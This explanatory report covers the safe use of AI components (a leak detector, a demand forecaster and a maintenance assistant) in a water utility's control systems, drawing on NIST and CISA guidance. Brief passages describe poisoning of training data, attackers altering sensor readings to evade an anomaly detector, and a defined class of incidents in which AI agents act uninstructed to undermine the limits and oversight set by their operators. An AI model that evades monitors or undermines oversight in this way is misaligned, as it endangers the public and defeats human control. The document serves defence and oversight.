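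C's position in the network depends on where staff use it. If an operator opens C on a control-room computer for convenience, that computer needs an internet connection, and C has in practice moved to Level 2. Organisations usually separate business and plant networks with a buffer, called a demilitarised zone, so that no computer on one side connects directly to the other. A web browser in the control room could bypass this buffer.

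### Revision 3 of NIST's OT guide and the draft of Revision 4

Revision 3 of SP 800-82 extended the guide from industrial control systems to OT in general. It explains how to set up a security programme, assess risk and design a network with several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. The layers cover security management, physical security, networks, hardware and software.

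The guide also describes safety instrumented systems, which are useful models for controlling AI. Each has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so it still works if that system fails. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities typically have one. A pump station probably does not, but a cheap float switch can work on the same principle. It starts the pump when the water falls below a certain height, without using the PLC or its level sensor.

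Some newer safety systems exchange information with the control system. Stouffer and colleagues see an advantage in sending information from the safety system to the control system. In a plant with AI, traffic from the control system to the safety system needs more care, because a model that can write to the control system should have no route to the safety thresholds.

When NIST began Revision 3, it proposed guidance on AI and machine learning, but none of the revision's six chapters has a section devoted to AI. In January 2026, NIST proposed AI again as a technology that Revision 4 might cover, along with digital twins, cloud services and the detection of abnormal behaviour.

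NIST released the initial public draft of Revision 4 on September 21, 2026. NIST's announcement lists expanded guidance on asset inventories and network monitoring, new material on cloud services, and network designs that protect the functions used to manage the system. It does not name AI or machine learning among the main changes, though the draft may still discuss them. Much of the listed material would help anyway. For example, a utility that monitors traffic to its PLCs could notice an unexpected command whether it came from B, an intruder or a contractor's laptop.

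The draft also applies "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and message even inside the organisation's network, because an attacker may already be there. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* describes a separate guide in which US government agencies warn that IT methods do not transfer directly to OT. Where equipment cannot support modern safeguards, the agencies recommend substitutes such as closer monitoring and strict access rules. The gateway in front of B's old PLC would be another substitute.

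Appendix F contains the OT control overlay in Revision 3 but discusses the federal Risk Management Framework in the draft of Revision 4, so a contract that cites Appendix F should name the revision.

### Four principles for AI in OT

The December 2025 guidance is more specific about AI than either revision appears to be. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies organize their advice around four principles.

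The first principle is to understand AI, including the ways it fails. The agencies want the operator, the manufacturer, the OT supplier and any contractor to agree on who is responsible for each part of the system. They also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a machine's vibration, and writing procedures for what to do when the output is wrong. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A language model can help a technician find the right page of a manual, but it should not decide whether a pump is safe to open.

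The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the task. The agencies advise comparing it with established technology and setting measurable goals before buying. In their example, an operator wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The AI has to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data collection can use no more than 80% of the network's capacity. The utility could set similar goals for B, such as a 10% saving on electricity with no increase in low-tank alarms.

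This principle also covers data and suppliers. The agencies single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and other engineering documents for special protection because they remain useful to attackers for years. The utility should check whether it has uploaded any of these documents to C. Operators should demand that vendors provide a list of software components, a warning if the vendor learns that the AI can give improper advice, and the ability to switch AI features on or off. They should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection.

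The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent way in. This works well for A, which needs only readings. B is more difficult because it has to send schedules back. B could leave each schedule in the buffer between the two networks, where a program on the plant side would collect it, check it and pass it on, so that B never connects to a PLC itself.

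Under the third principle, operators should govern and test AI within their existing security programme, with senior leaders, OT specialists and the cybersecurity team taking part. Operators should test a new system on separate equipment first, then on more realistic equipment that can include real controllers, and only then in the plant. B's contractor could connect a spare PLC to a simulated tank and run a month of schedules in an afternoon. The agencies also advise setting thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. They acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly address IT.

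The fourth principle concerns oversight and safe failure. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and define safe limits for the equipment. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so an investigator can see whether the AI or a human operator changed a schedule. Existing safety and incident procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

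The agencies also want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a leak-detection system checks its readings once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.5% of normal checks. It will produce about seven false alarms a day. If the utility has one real leak a month, operators will see more than 200 false alarms for each real leak, and they will probably stop investigating alarms long before the leak occurs.

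The guidance has two weaknesses for a small utility. It contains dozens of measures without ranking them, and a utility with one computer specialist cannot do them all. It also advises operators to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", but does not specify how much control is too much.

### Four levels of authority for component B

The utility could give B any of four levels of authority. B now has direct control, because its schedules go to the PLCs without anyone's approval.

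| B's authority | Worst credible failure | Independent safety limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only: B shows a demand forecast | Staff trust a low forecast and dismantle a pump on a day of heavy demand, so the tank runs dry | A rule that repairs start only with a full tank and a working standby pump | Demand in the same week last year |
| Advice: B suggests a schedule, which an operator enters | The operator enters too little pumping while the level sensor is frozen | A float switch that starts the pump without the PLC | The fixed timetable |
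| Action after approval: B prepares a schedule and an operator releases it | The operator approves a bad schedule for all 12 stations, or somebody edits it after approval | The float switch, and a gateway that rejects unsafe values and unapproved changes | The PLCs use the fixed timetable if no approved schedule arrives by midnight |
| Direct control: B sends the schedule itself | A faulty or altered schedule keeps switching the pumps on and off, and the pressure waves burst a main | The float switch, the gateway's limits, and a timer at each station that enforces a rest between starts | The PLCs return to the timetable whenever a schedule is missing, late or rejected |

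Even display alone can cause harm. The PLC's two-metre rule would not help in the first case, because a PLC cannot start a dismantled pump. As B's authority increases, the same mistake can spread to more stations and leave people less time to notice it.

The level also depends on what B's server can technically do, whatever the utility calls the arrangement. If B only displays forecasts but its server can write to the PLCs, an intruder on that server can control them directly. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could. According to Help Net Security, several companies often supply parts of such a system, and none of them documents whether the whole system can send commands. The utility could test this by trying to change a harmless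 setting on a spare PLC from B's server.

Few operators seem to have formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity. Only 11.9% of respondents to another survey had done so, according to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Nozomi sells OT security products and sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

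In his SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends several checks between the AI and the controller, including rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how quickly values can change, flagging anything outside the normal range, and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety.

B's gateway could make the most important check with simple arithmetic:

expected level = current level + (water pumped − water used) / floor area of the tank

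Suppose a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres holds four metres of water at 10 p.m. B orders 250 cubic metres of pumping overnight. According to last week's records, the town uses 150 cubic metres overnight and 300 during the morning peak. The tank should reach five metres by dawn and fall to two after the peak, so the gateway accepts the schedule.

If somebody changed 250 to 100, the tank would reach only 3.5 metres by dawn, and without more pumping it would fall to 0.5 metres after the peak. The gateway has a minimum of 1.5 metres, so it would reject the schedule and the PLC would use the fixed timetable.

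The PLC's own rule would also help, but much later. If the peak lasts two hours, the level falls from 3.5 metres to 2 in the first hour before the pump starts. The pump adds 80 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 150, so the level falls another 0.7 metres in the second hour. The town still has water, but only 1.3 metres remain for firefighting.

The gateway must not use B's own forecast for this calculation, because if the forecast were wrong, the gateway would approve a schedule based on the same error. It should also read a second level gauge, since a frozen sensor could otherwise give B and the gateway the same wrong reading.

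### Does human approval make component B safe?

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend involving people in critical decisions. An operator who approves schedules may know things that aren't in B's data, such as that a brewery opens on Monday or that a repair crew has closed a main. Making these decisions also keeps the operator in practice. But approval protects the town only if the operator has enough time, attention and skill to recognise a bad schedule.

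B's nightly schedule gives the operator several hours to decide. If the contractor upgraded B to adjust each of the 12 stations every five minutes, the operator would receive 144 requests an hour, or one every 25 seconds. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. At that speed, automatic limits have to constrain the system, and the operator can usefully decide only whether to switch it off.

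Even the nightly version is hard to review. Twelve stations with 24 hourly settings each have 288 settings in total, so an operator with ten minutes has about two seconds per setting. The utility could make this easier by highlighting only the settings that differ clearly from last week's.

Overreliance is a problem even when the operator has plenty of time. If B has been right for 300 nights, the operator has little reason to expect a mistake on the next. IIoT World reports that Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace described two opposite errors among analysts using AI detection tools. In automation bias, analysts accept the AI's output without checking it. In algorithm aversion, they distrust the AI after false alarms, even if it performs better than they do. Carignan was discussing security analysts rather than pump operators, and Darktrace sells such tools. Both errors are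 still plausible for B's operator, who might also reject several good schedules after seeing one bad one.

Operator approval reduces risk even when it is imperfect. Suppose B produces a dangerous schedule on one night in 500, and the operator catches 60% of them. A dangerous schedule then gets through on one night in 1,250. If the gateway alone catches 95%, one gets through on one night in 10,000, and with both safeguards, on one night in 25,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the last one assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. That figure is too optimistic if the operator relaxes because the gateway exists, or reads the same frozen sensor.

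Defenders of approval can reply that the utility can improve the 60%. It could ask operators to write down how much pumping they expect before they see B's schedule, then compare the two instead of just accepting B's. To measure operators' attention rather than guess at it, the utility could also put deliberately faulty schedules into a training copy of the system and count how many they reject.

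Lost manual skill takes longer to appear. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. An operator who has approved B's schedules for five years may no longer remember how long to run each pump before a hot weekend, and a new employee may never have learned. The best remedy is regular practice, such as having operators plan the pumping themselves one day a month. This uses a little extra electricity, but it also lets the utility test the fixed timetable.

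Approval is therefore useful for B, where decisions are slow and local knowledge matters. The float switch is still necessary because it works even when nobody is watching the screen.

### Operating with the links cut

During a serious attack, the utility may have to disconnect its plant from the outside world. CISA launched its CI Fortify initiative in May 2026 to help operators maintain essential services during large cyberattacks and geopolitical crises. MeriTalk reports that operators should prepare to work without the internet, telephones, cloud services or outside suppliers. CISA and its partners published guidance on isolating vital systems in July, and in September CISA was preparing further guidance on recovery. The aim is to preserve a "minimum viable set of operations", in the words of Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist in industrial control.

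For the utility, that minimum is probably treating water, checking its quality and keeping the tanks full. None of its three AI components is essential to this, but each would behave differently once the links were cut.

C would stop immediately, because its model runs on the provider's servers. The technicians would also lose access to the documents stored there, so the utility needs its own copies of every manual and work order. It could run a smaller language model on site, but somebody would have to maintain it, and printed manuals are cheaper.

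B would keep working on the utility's own server, but without new weather data or monthly retraining. It could use average demand from recent weeks and would slowly become less accurate. If the contractor hosted B in the cloud, no new schedule would arrive, and a PLC that repeated the last one could still be following Sunday's schedule on Wednesday. Every schedule should therefore expire after 24 hours, after which the PLC returns to the fixed timetable.

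A would also keep running, although its vendor could not send updates. If distant pump stations send their readings over a mobile network that the utility has cut off, A would stop receiving them. It might treat the missing data as dozens of anomalies and fill the control room with alarms at a critical time. The vendor should ensure that A reports a lost connection as a single event.

Isolation also improves security by closing any cloud route an attacker could use to send commands to the plant. The disruption it causes depends on how well people can manage without the disconnected services.

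A second SANS survey suggests that many industrial organisations could not run manually for long. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), from its ninth annual survey of industrial security, reports that only 15% could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* adds that 40% of the nearly 700 respondents did not know whether they could. If their main automation vendor disappeared, 58% would shut down or be unable to operate within a year.

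These are respondents' own estimates, from many industries. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Zorz, 2026) reports that heads of security were more confident than engineers, so the estimates depend partly on who was asked. A water system with full tanks on a hill may also cope better than a refinery. The share who did not know, 40%, may be more useful, since an operator can reduce that uncertainty with a test.

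The utility can estimate how long its staff could start and stop the pumps by hand if attackers had also compromised the PLCs. Visiting each of the 12 stations twice a day, at half an hour per visit including the drive, takes 12 hours of work every day. A handful of operators who also have to run the treatment plant might manage this for two days but would struggle for two weeks. If the PLCs are still trustworthy, their fixed rules can do most of this work, which is a good reason to protect them before any AI component.

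In the SANS survey, 46% of organisations that tested recovery plans for their industrial systems at least once a year could restore their most critical facility within the first day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Organisations that test may also have more money and staff, which could explain part of the difference. SANS recommends that tests include the operators who would run the plant by hand. Rogers suggests starting small, and the utility could begin with one pump station for one afternoon. A later test of the whole system might reveal problems that a small one cannot, such as two stations that need the same portable generator.

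## Testing, monitoring and responding to incidents

A fallback protects the town only if somebody notices that an AI component has gone wrong and switches to the fallback. The water utility needs evidence that each component works before it goes live, a way to notice when it stops working, and records for finding out why.

### Four kinds of evidence for component A

NIST groups these checks under the abbreviation TEVV, for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and expects them throughout an AI system's life. The terms overlap in ordinary use, so the table gives a workable definition of each, with a check the utility could run on component A, its anomaly detector.

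| Part | Meaning | A check on component A |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running the system on chosen inputs and recording what it does | Replay 20 past leaks and 30 quiet days, and count the leaks detected and the false alarms |
| Evaluation | Judging whether the results are good enough | Compare A's results with those of the fixed low-pressure alarms the utility already has |
| Verification | Confirming that the system meets its written specification | Disconnect a sensor and check that A reports the loss within one minute, as the contract requires |
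| Validation | Confirming that the system serves its intended use | Open a hydrant at 2 a.m. and see whether the night operator sends somebody to the right street |

A could pass verification but fail validation. If its alarms appear promptly on a screen that nobody watches at night, A meets the contract, but a leak that starts at night continues until morning. Replaying recordings would not reveal this problem.

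Exercises with simulated attackers can expose the same weakness. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA to test them. At one, CISA's team broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff flagging it. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. Two cases are too few to show how common either result is.

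In the December 2025 preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues recommend "evaluation gates", which are tests that block a model's deployment if its safety or quality drops. The utility should set the pass mark before the vendor delivers A, because staff who have already paid for a detector may persuade themselves that a score of 14 leaks out of 20 is acceptable. The utility can automate the replay and repeat it for every update. The hydrant test takes a night's work, so running it once a year and after any change in who receives the alarms would be more realistic.

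### Why a high score on recorded attacks may not last

A's vendor may advertise an excellent score on a public dataset, but such datasets are often small. The SWaT recordings used in the poisoning experiment, for example, cover only 11 days and 36 attacks. They include no change of season, so they cannot show how many false alarms A would raise when the town starts watering its gardens. A vendor that adjusts its detector until it catches all 36 attacks also has little evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

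One remedy is to test on data that the developer has never seen. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov. The utility can do the same on a small scale by giving the vendor half of its recorded leaks and keeping the other half for the acceptance test.

Attackers in recorded data also don't react to the detector. In the concealment experiment on WADI, altering the readings of four sensors cut the share of attack moments the detector flagged from 68% to 12%. A test on the original recordings would not have shown this drop.

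The scoring method can inflate results further. Many researchers use a rule called point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. They reason that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating, but the rule also rewards detectors that raise alarms at random.

Suppose a test recording lasts four days, or 5,760 minutes, and contains two attacks of 300 minutes each. A useless detector ignores the sensors and raises an alarm in a random 1% of minutes. The chance that it raises at least one alarm during a given attack is:

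1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Under point adjustment, this detector gets credit for about 95% of the attack minutes and raises about 52 false alarms in the 5,160 normal minutes, so its F1 score is about 0.93. Without the adjustment, it gets credit only for the attack minutes it actually flags, about six of 600, and its F1 score is about 0.02.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random anomaly scores could appear to perform as well as the best published detectors on benchmarks including SWaT and WADI when results were evaluated with point adjustment.

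The utility should therefore ask A's vendor for separate figures on how many attacks A detected, how long each detection took, and how many false alarms A raised per day of normal operation. The random detector would look much worse on false alarms, with about 14 a day.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that checks its readings every minute and has a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. If an intruder attacks the plant for one hour a year and the detector flags 60% of those minutes, only about one alarm in 150 is real.

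A common remedy is to alert the operator only after several alarms in a row. If each minute has the same chance p of an alarm, and the minutes are independent, the average number of minutes until r consecutive alarms is:

T = (1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p) × pʳ)

The formula gives the time between false alarms when p = 0.01, and the time A needs to detect a real attack when p is the share of attack minutes that A flags. The last column uses the 12% from the concealment experiment.

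| Consecutive alarms required | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect an attack flagged 60% of the time | Time to detect an attack flagged 12% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 7 days | 4.4 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 3 | About 700 days | 9 minutes | 11 hours |

If A flagged every minute of an attack, requiring three alarms would delay the alert by only two minutes. But if the attacker conceals most of the attack, the same rule could delay the alert by half a day, and a tank could be empty by then.

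The 700-day figure is also far too optimistic because false alarms are rarely independent. A crew that flushes a hydrant disturbs the pressure for several minutes, and a frozen sensor repeats the same wrong reading until someone repairs it. Some detectors also average their error over several time steps, so successive alarms depend partly on the same readings.

If A still raises false alarms in 1% of normal minutes, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next minute, the alarms come in runs that last ten minutes on average. A day's 14.4 alarm minutes form about 1.44 runs, and 81% of runs last at least three minutes. The operators would get about 1.2 false alerts a day, roughly 800 times the table's figure.

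Alarms during a real attack are not independent either. An attack that A detects may set off a long run of alarms almost at once, while another may set off none. To avoid guessing, the utility can replay data from 90 quiet days and its recorded leaks through A and count the alerts under each rule.

Combining different kinds of evidence often works better than waiting for more alarms from the same sensors. A hydrant flush and a frozen level gauge can both set off alarms for ten minutes, but the frozen gauge will also disagree with a second gauge, and the maintenance log will show the flush. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to tune their monitoring until false positives and false negatives reach "acceptable levels", which each organisation sets for itself. For a control room with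 one operator per shift, one false alert a week might be a reasonable starting point.

### Monitoring for drift

Component B, the demand forecaster, is the easiest of the three to monitor, because the utility can check its forecast against the meters every day. The utility had earlier proposed returning to the fixed timetable if the error exceeded 15% on three consecutive days. That rule would catch a sudden failure, but it would miss a forecast that was 10% too low every day for a year.

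A running total of the errors, which engineers call a cumulative sum, is more sensitive to small errors that persist. Let e be the percentage by which actual demand exceeds the forecast. Each day, the utility updates the total S:

S(new) = S + e − 4, or zero if the result is negative

Subtracting 4 each day allows for ordinary errors, and an alarm sounds when S passes 20. One hot day with an error of 18% raises S from 0 to 14, and an accurate forecast the next day lowers it to 10, so the alarm does not sound. Errors of 9%, 11%, 10% and 12% on four consecutive days raise S to 5, 12, 18 and 26, which sets off the alarm. The utility can choose the 4 and the 20 by replaying last year's forecasts, and keep a second total for forecasts that are too high.

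Component A can't be checked daily in this way, because nobody knows how many leaks it missed. The utility has to look for indirect signs, such as a change in the weekly number of alarms, and replay recorded leaks through A every few months. For component C, the maintenance assistant, a senior technician could check a sample of answers against the manuals. Megas and colleagues give their highest priority to monitoring AI systems' inputs and outputs, and to monitoring outside providers such as C's.

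### What counts as an incident

SP 800-61 Revision 3, NIST's guide to incident response (Nelson et al., finalised in April 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. The term "cybersecurity incident" is narrower and covers occurrences that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violate or imminently threaten to violate laws or security policies.

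By these definitions, every schedule B sends is an event, a bad schedule caused by drift is an adverse event, and poisoned training data are an incident. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, use "AI incident" more broadly, to cover both unintentional failures such as data drift and intentional ones such as poisoning. The broader term is more practical on the first morning, when the operators can see that B is wrong but not why.

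MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI but has set no deadline. One part of the update would cover attacks, and another may cover misuse and malfunctions. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) pointed out that Revision 3 does not assume that defenders use AI, and asked which example incidents would justify new guidance.

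NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary document published in October, adds another category of incident, the "SI control incident". In this type of incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, so actions caused by prompt injection or an intentional backdoor do not qualify.

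### Component B begins to underpredict demand

B's contractor delivers a new model on June 1. On each of the next four days, the town uses about 10% more water than B forecast, and the running total sets off the alarm on June 5. As in the brewery example, the PLCs' two-metre rule keeps the town supplied, but the tanks hold less water for firefighting.

That evening, the operator returns the pumps to the fixed timetable. The Cybersecurity Framework places this step, containment, under Respond, but the utility should take it before finishing the analysis under Detect. The timetable uses a little more electricity and the operator can reverse the decision at any time, whereas a large fire could break out during another week of bad schedules.

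The utility leaves A and C running because its logs show that the bad schedules came only from B. Japan AISI, Japan's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may suspend far more than they need to if they cannot see how far an AI incident extends. Without separate logs, a manager might have switched off all three components, including the one that detects leaks.

The next morning, the computer specialist tries to find out whether the cause is drift, a fault or an attack.

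| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the extra demand real? | Compare the pump stations' flow meters with the treatment plant's own meter | They agree within 1% |
| Has the town changed? | Run May's model on the same June inputs | Its forecasts are within 3% of actual demand |
| Did somebody replace the model file? | Compare its hash with the contractor's signed list | They match |
| Did the training data change? | Compare the utility's original meter records with the cleaned records that the contractor returned | The highest flows are missing from the cleaned records |

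The first result makes a faulty or falsified flow meter unlikely. The second makes drift unlikely, because a change in the town should have reduced the accuracy of May's model at least as much as June's. It also rules out the weather data as the cause, since both models used it. The matching hash suggests that the installed file is the one the contractor released. The specialist concludes that something went wrong while the contractor was preparing the data.

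The cause could still be a mistake or an attack. The contractor's cleaning program removes odd readings, and a wrong setting could have made it remove genuine peaks. An intruder at the contractor could also have changed that setting on purpose. The utility cannot tell which happened from its own records, so it has to ask for the contractor's logs.

The utility can declare an incident before it knows whether tampering occurred. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying incident criteria to both what an organisation knows and what it assumes about an event, while accounting for known false positives. Tampering is plausible here and a false declaration would do little harm, so the utility should treat the case as an attack until the contractor shows otherwise.

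### Preserving the evidence and telling the supplier

Before anyone repairs B, the specialist copies the June model, its training data, each night's inputs and schedules, and the relevant logs. Megas and colleagues give top priority to tracking dataset versions, the training date and the model's hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how many past weeks the model considers. If the contractor sent a corrected model and deleted the old data, nobody could find out what had happened.

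The failure should be easy to reproduce because B is deterministic. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that other AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. For C, the utility would need to have saved the original answer and the documents C retrieved, because asking the same question again might produce a harmless reply.

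The utility tells the contractor what it has found and asks it to preserve its logs and stop retraining B. Calling the number in the contract is safer than sending email, which an intruder at the contractor might read. Megas and colleagues consider such coordination appropriate when outside companies provide AI services. The contractor should also check its other customers' models, since the same cleaning program may have damaged them too.

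Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue unnoticed. The specialist therefore checks where else the contractor's account has logged in, and whether A or the billing computer uses the cleaned records. Nelson and colleagues also advise sharing information with other organisations in the sector, so the utility could alert WaterISAC during the investigation.

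### Restoring an old model or retraining

Megas and colleagues describe recovery methods that range from restoring data or updating software to rolling back to an older version and, in the most complicated cases, completely retraining the model. Choosing the wrong method could make the problem worse.

| Cause | Effect of restoring an older model | Effect of retraining on recent records |
|---|---|---|
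| Drift | The older model knows even less about the new demand | The model learns the new demand |
| A faulty meter | The older model still receives the false readings | The model learns the false readings |
| Bad training data | The forecasts recover if the older model predates the problem | The model learns the bad data again |

The evidence suggests that the training data was bad, so the utility plans to restore May's model. It first compares May's cleaned records with the originals, because the older model may have a milder form of the same flaw. If peaks were missing from May's cleaned records too, the specialist would have to try April's model. Megas and colleagues also recommend regularly testing older models for drift, and May's model has just passed one such test by forecasting June correctly.

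The restored model is temporary, because it will drift. The contractor then retrains B on trusted data, meaning original meter records whose hashes match those stored each night and whose totals agree with the treatment plant's meter. This time, the utility compares the cleaned records with the originals before training begins. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to fix the root causes before putting a restored system back into production, so the contractor must first repair its program or remove the intruder.

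At first, the new model displays forecasts without controlling any pumps. If its running total stays below the alarm limit for two weeks, the utility lets B send schedules again. If the contractor is still investigating, two weeks may not be enough, because nobody yet knows what the intruder could change.

An operator could skip this last check because of the draft profile's layout. Megas and colleagues recommend checking restored models for leftover poisoning and normal accuracy, but only in the column on AI used for cyber defence. The column for other AI systems, including B, gives the outcome the lowest priority, 3, and adds only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. An operator could miss their advice to define in advance when to roll back an AI component for the same reason. The utility should follow both pieces of advice for B.

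Afterwards, the utility writes a report on the incident, the response and the lessons. One lesson is that automatically comparing the original and cleaned records would have revealed the missing peaks on the day the data arrived, before the June model scheduled any pumps.

### Records the utility must already have

The investigation took one morning because the specialist could find May's model and the cleaned data. That would not have been possible if the utility had started keeping records only after the alarm.

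| Record | What it made possible in June |
|---|---|
| Every version of B, with its hash, installation date and test results | Running May's model and checking that nobody had replaced June's |
| Original and cleaned training data, with hashes and training settings | Finding the missing peaks and retraining from trusted data |
| B's inputs, forecasts and schedules for every night | Reproducing the errors |
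| Readings from the treatment plant's meter | Confirming that the extra demand was real |
| Logins and changes on the database, scheduling server and PLCs | Limiting the search for an intruder |
| A diary of repairs, hydrant flushing and new customers | Ruling out ordinary explanations |
| Contacts and duties in the contractor's contract | Getting the contractor's logs |

The utility should store copies where B's server and the contractor's account cannot change them. Two years would be a sensible minimum, since a slow poisoning attack can last for months and the best comparison is often the same month a year earlier. B's records are mostly hourly numbers, so storage would cost very little.

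MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents wanted to preserve prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators, but also to protect the sensitive information in them. C's records might include plant diagrams and questions about broken safety equipment. The utility could restrict who can read these records and keep them for a shorter time, extending the period only when it suspects an incident.

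NIST is also considering changes to SP 800-92, its log management guide, to cover events in a model's lifecycle and evidence for investigations. Until NIST publishes them, the utility has to write these requirements into its contracts. The contract with B's contractor should state which logs the contractor must keep and how long it must keep the data used to develop each model it delivers.

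## Whether voluntary guidance binds operators and whether it works

The tests, records and fallbacks described so far would take the water utility time and money. NIST cannot require the utility to adopt them, but other institutions sometimes can. A legislature can write a NIST document into a statute, a customer can write it into a contract, a court can use it to judge whether an operator was careful, and an insurer can ask about it before issuing a policy.

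### How guidance becomes binding

A legal duty comes from a statute or regulator, and the operator cannot negotiate it. Federal agencies have one under FISMA for their own information systems. In 2025, Montana created a much weaker one for operators who let AI control critical infrastructure.

A contract term binds only those who sign it. For example, DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in US defence contracts, requires contractors to apply the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171 to computers that hold sensitive defence information. If the contractor behind component B, the demand forecaster, also works for the Defense Department, it may already meet these requirements on some of its computers. The clause would not cover the town's water records, so the utility has to write its own terms.

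NIST guidance can also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. If B's schedules burst a main and flooded a cellar, the resident's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful utility would have done, and the utility could cite it in its own defence. The court would not have to accept either argument. Some states have made the defence more certain. Since 2018, Ohio has protected businesses from certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). That protection concerns stolen personal information, so it would not apply to the flood. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) does not explain how to allocate liability or evaluate vendors.

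Commercial expectation is the least formal of the four. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's private standard for AI agents, which maps to the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). An insurer that relies on such a standard could charge more, or refuse cover, if a customer ignored it. The AI RMF itself gives insurers little help in judging customers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) rates it strong on measurement but gives it "None" for market signal, a sign of quality that buyers can recognise. Any vendor can claim to follow the framework, and NIST issues no certificate that would identify the careful ones.

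### State laws that cite the AI RMF

Montana's Right to Compute Act became law in April 2025. Its section *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires an operator to develop a risk management policy if a critical AI system controls its facility "in whole or in part". The policy must be reasonable and consider the latest version of the AI RMF, the ISO 42001 standard for AI (misprinted in the statute as 4200), or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

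If the town were in Montana, this law could cover B because B partly controls the pumps. Component A, the anomaly detector, and component C, the maintenance assistant, control nothing. The law requires a policy only "after deploying the system", so B could run the pumps before anyone had written down its risks. Because the law uses the word "considers", a manager could also read the AI RMF, reject most of it for stated reasons, and still argue that the policy was reasonable.

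The original bill also required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. For B, this would have meant a working switch back to the fixed timetable. The legislature kept the requirement for a document but removed this one, which an inspector could have tested at the pump station.

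The legal benefit of following NIST guidance can disappear quickly. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving certain facts, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. Texas has offered a defence since January 2026 to organisations that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Texas law mainly prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as deliberate discrimination, so it has little bearing on operational errors like a badly scheduled pump.

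### Rules for electricity and water

Electricity companies have binding cybersecurity rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for power plants and high-voltage lines, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, FERC approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards that allow for virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several virtual ones. It also approved new requirements for systems whose failure would have a low impact, including password safeguards for remote users and intrusion detection. These changes are not specific to AI, but an AI model on a covered system would benefit from them like any other program.

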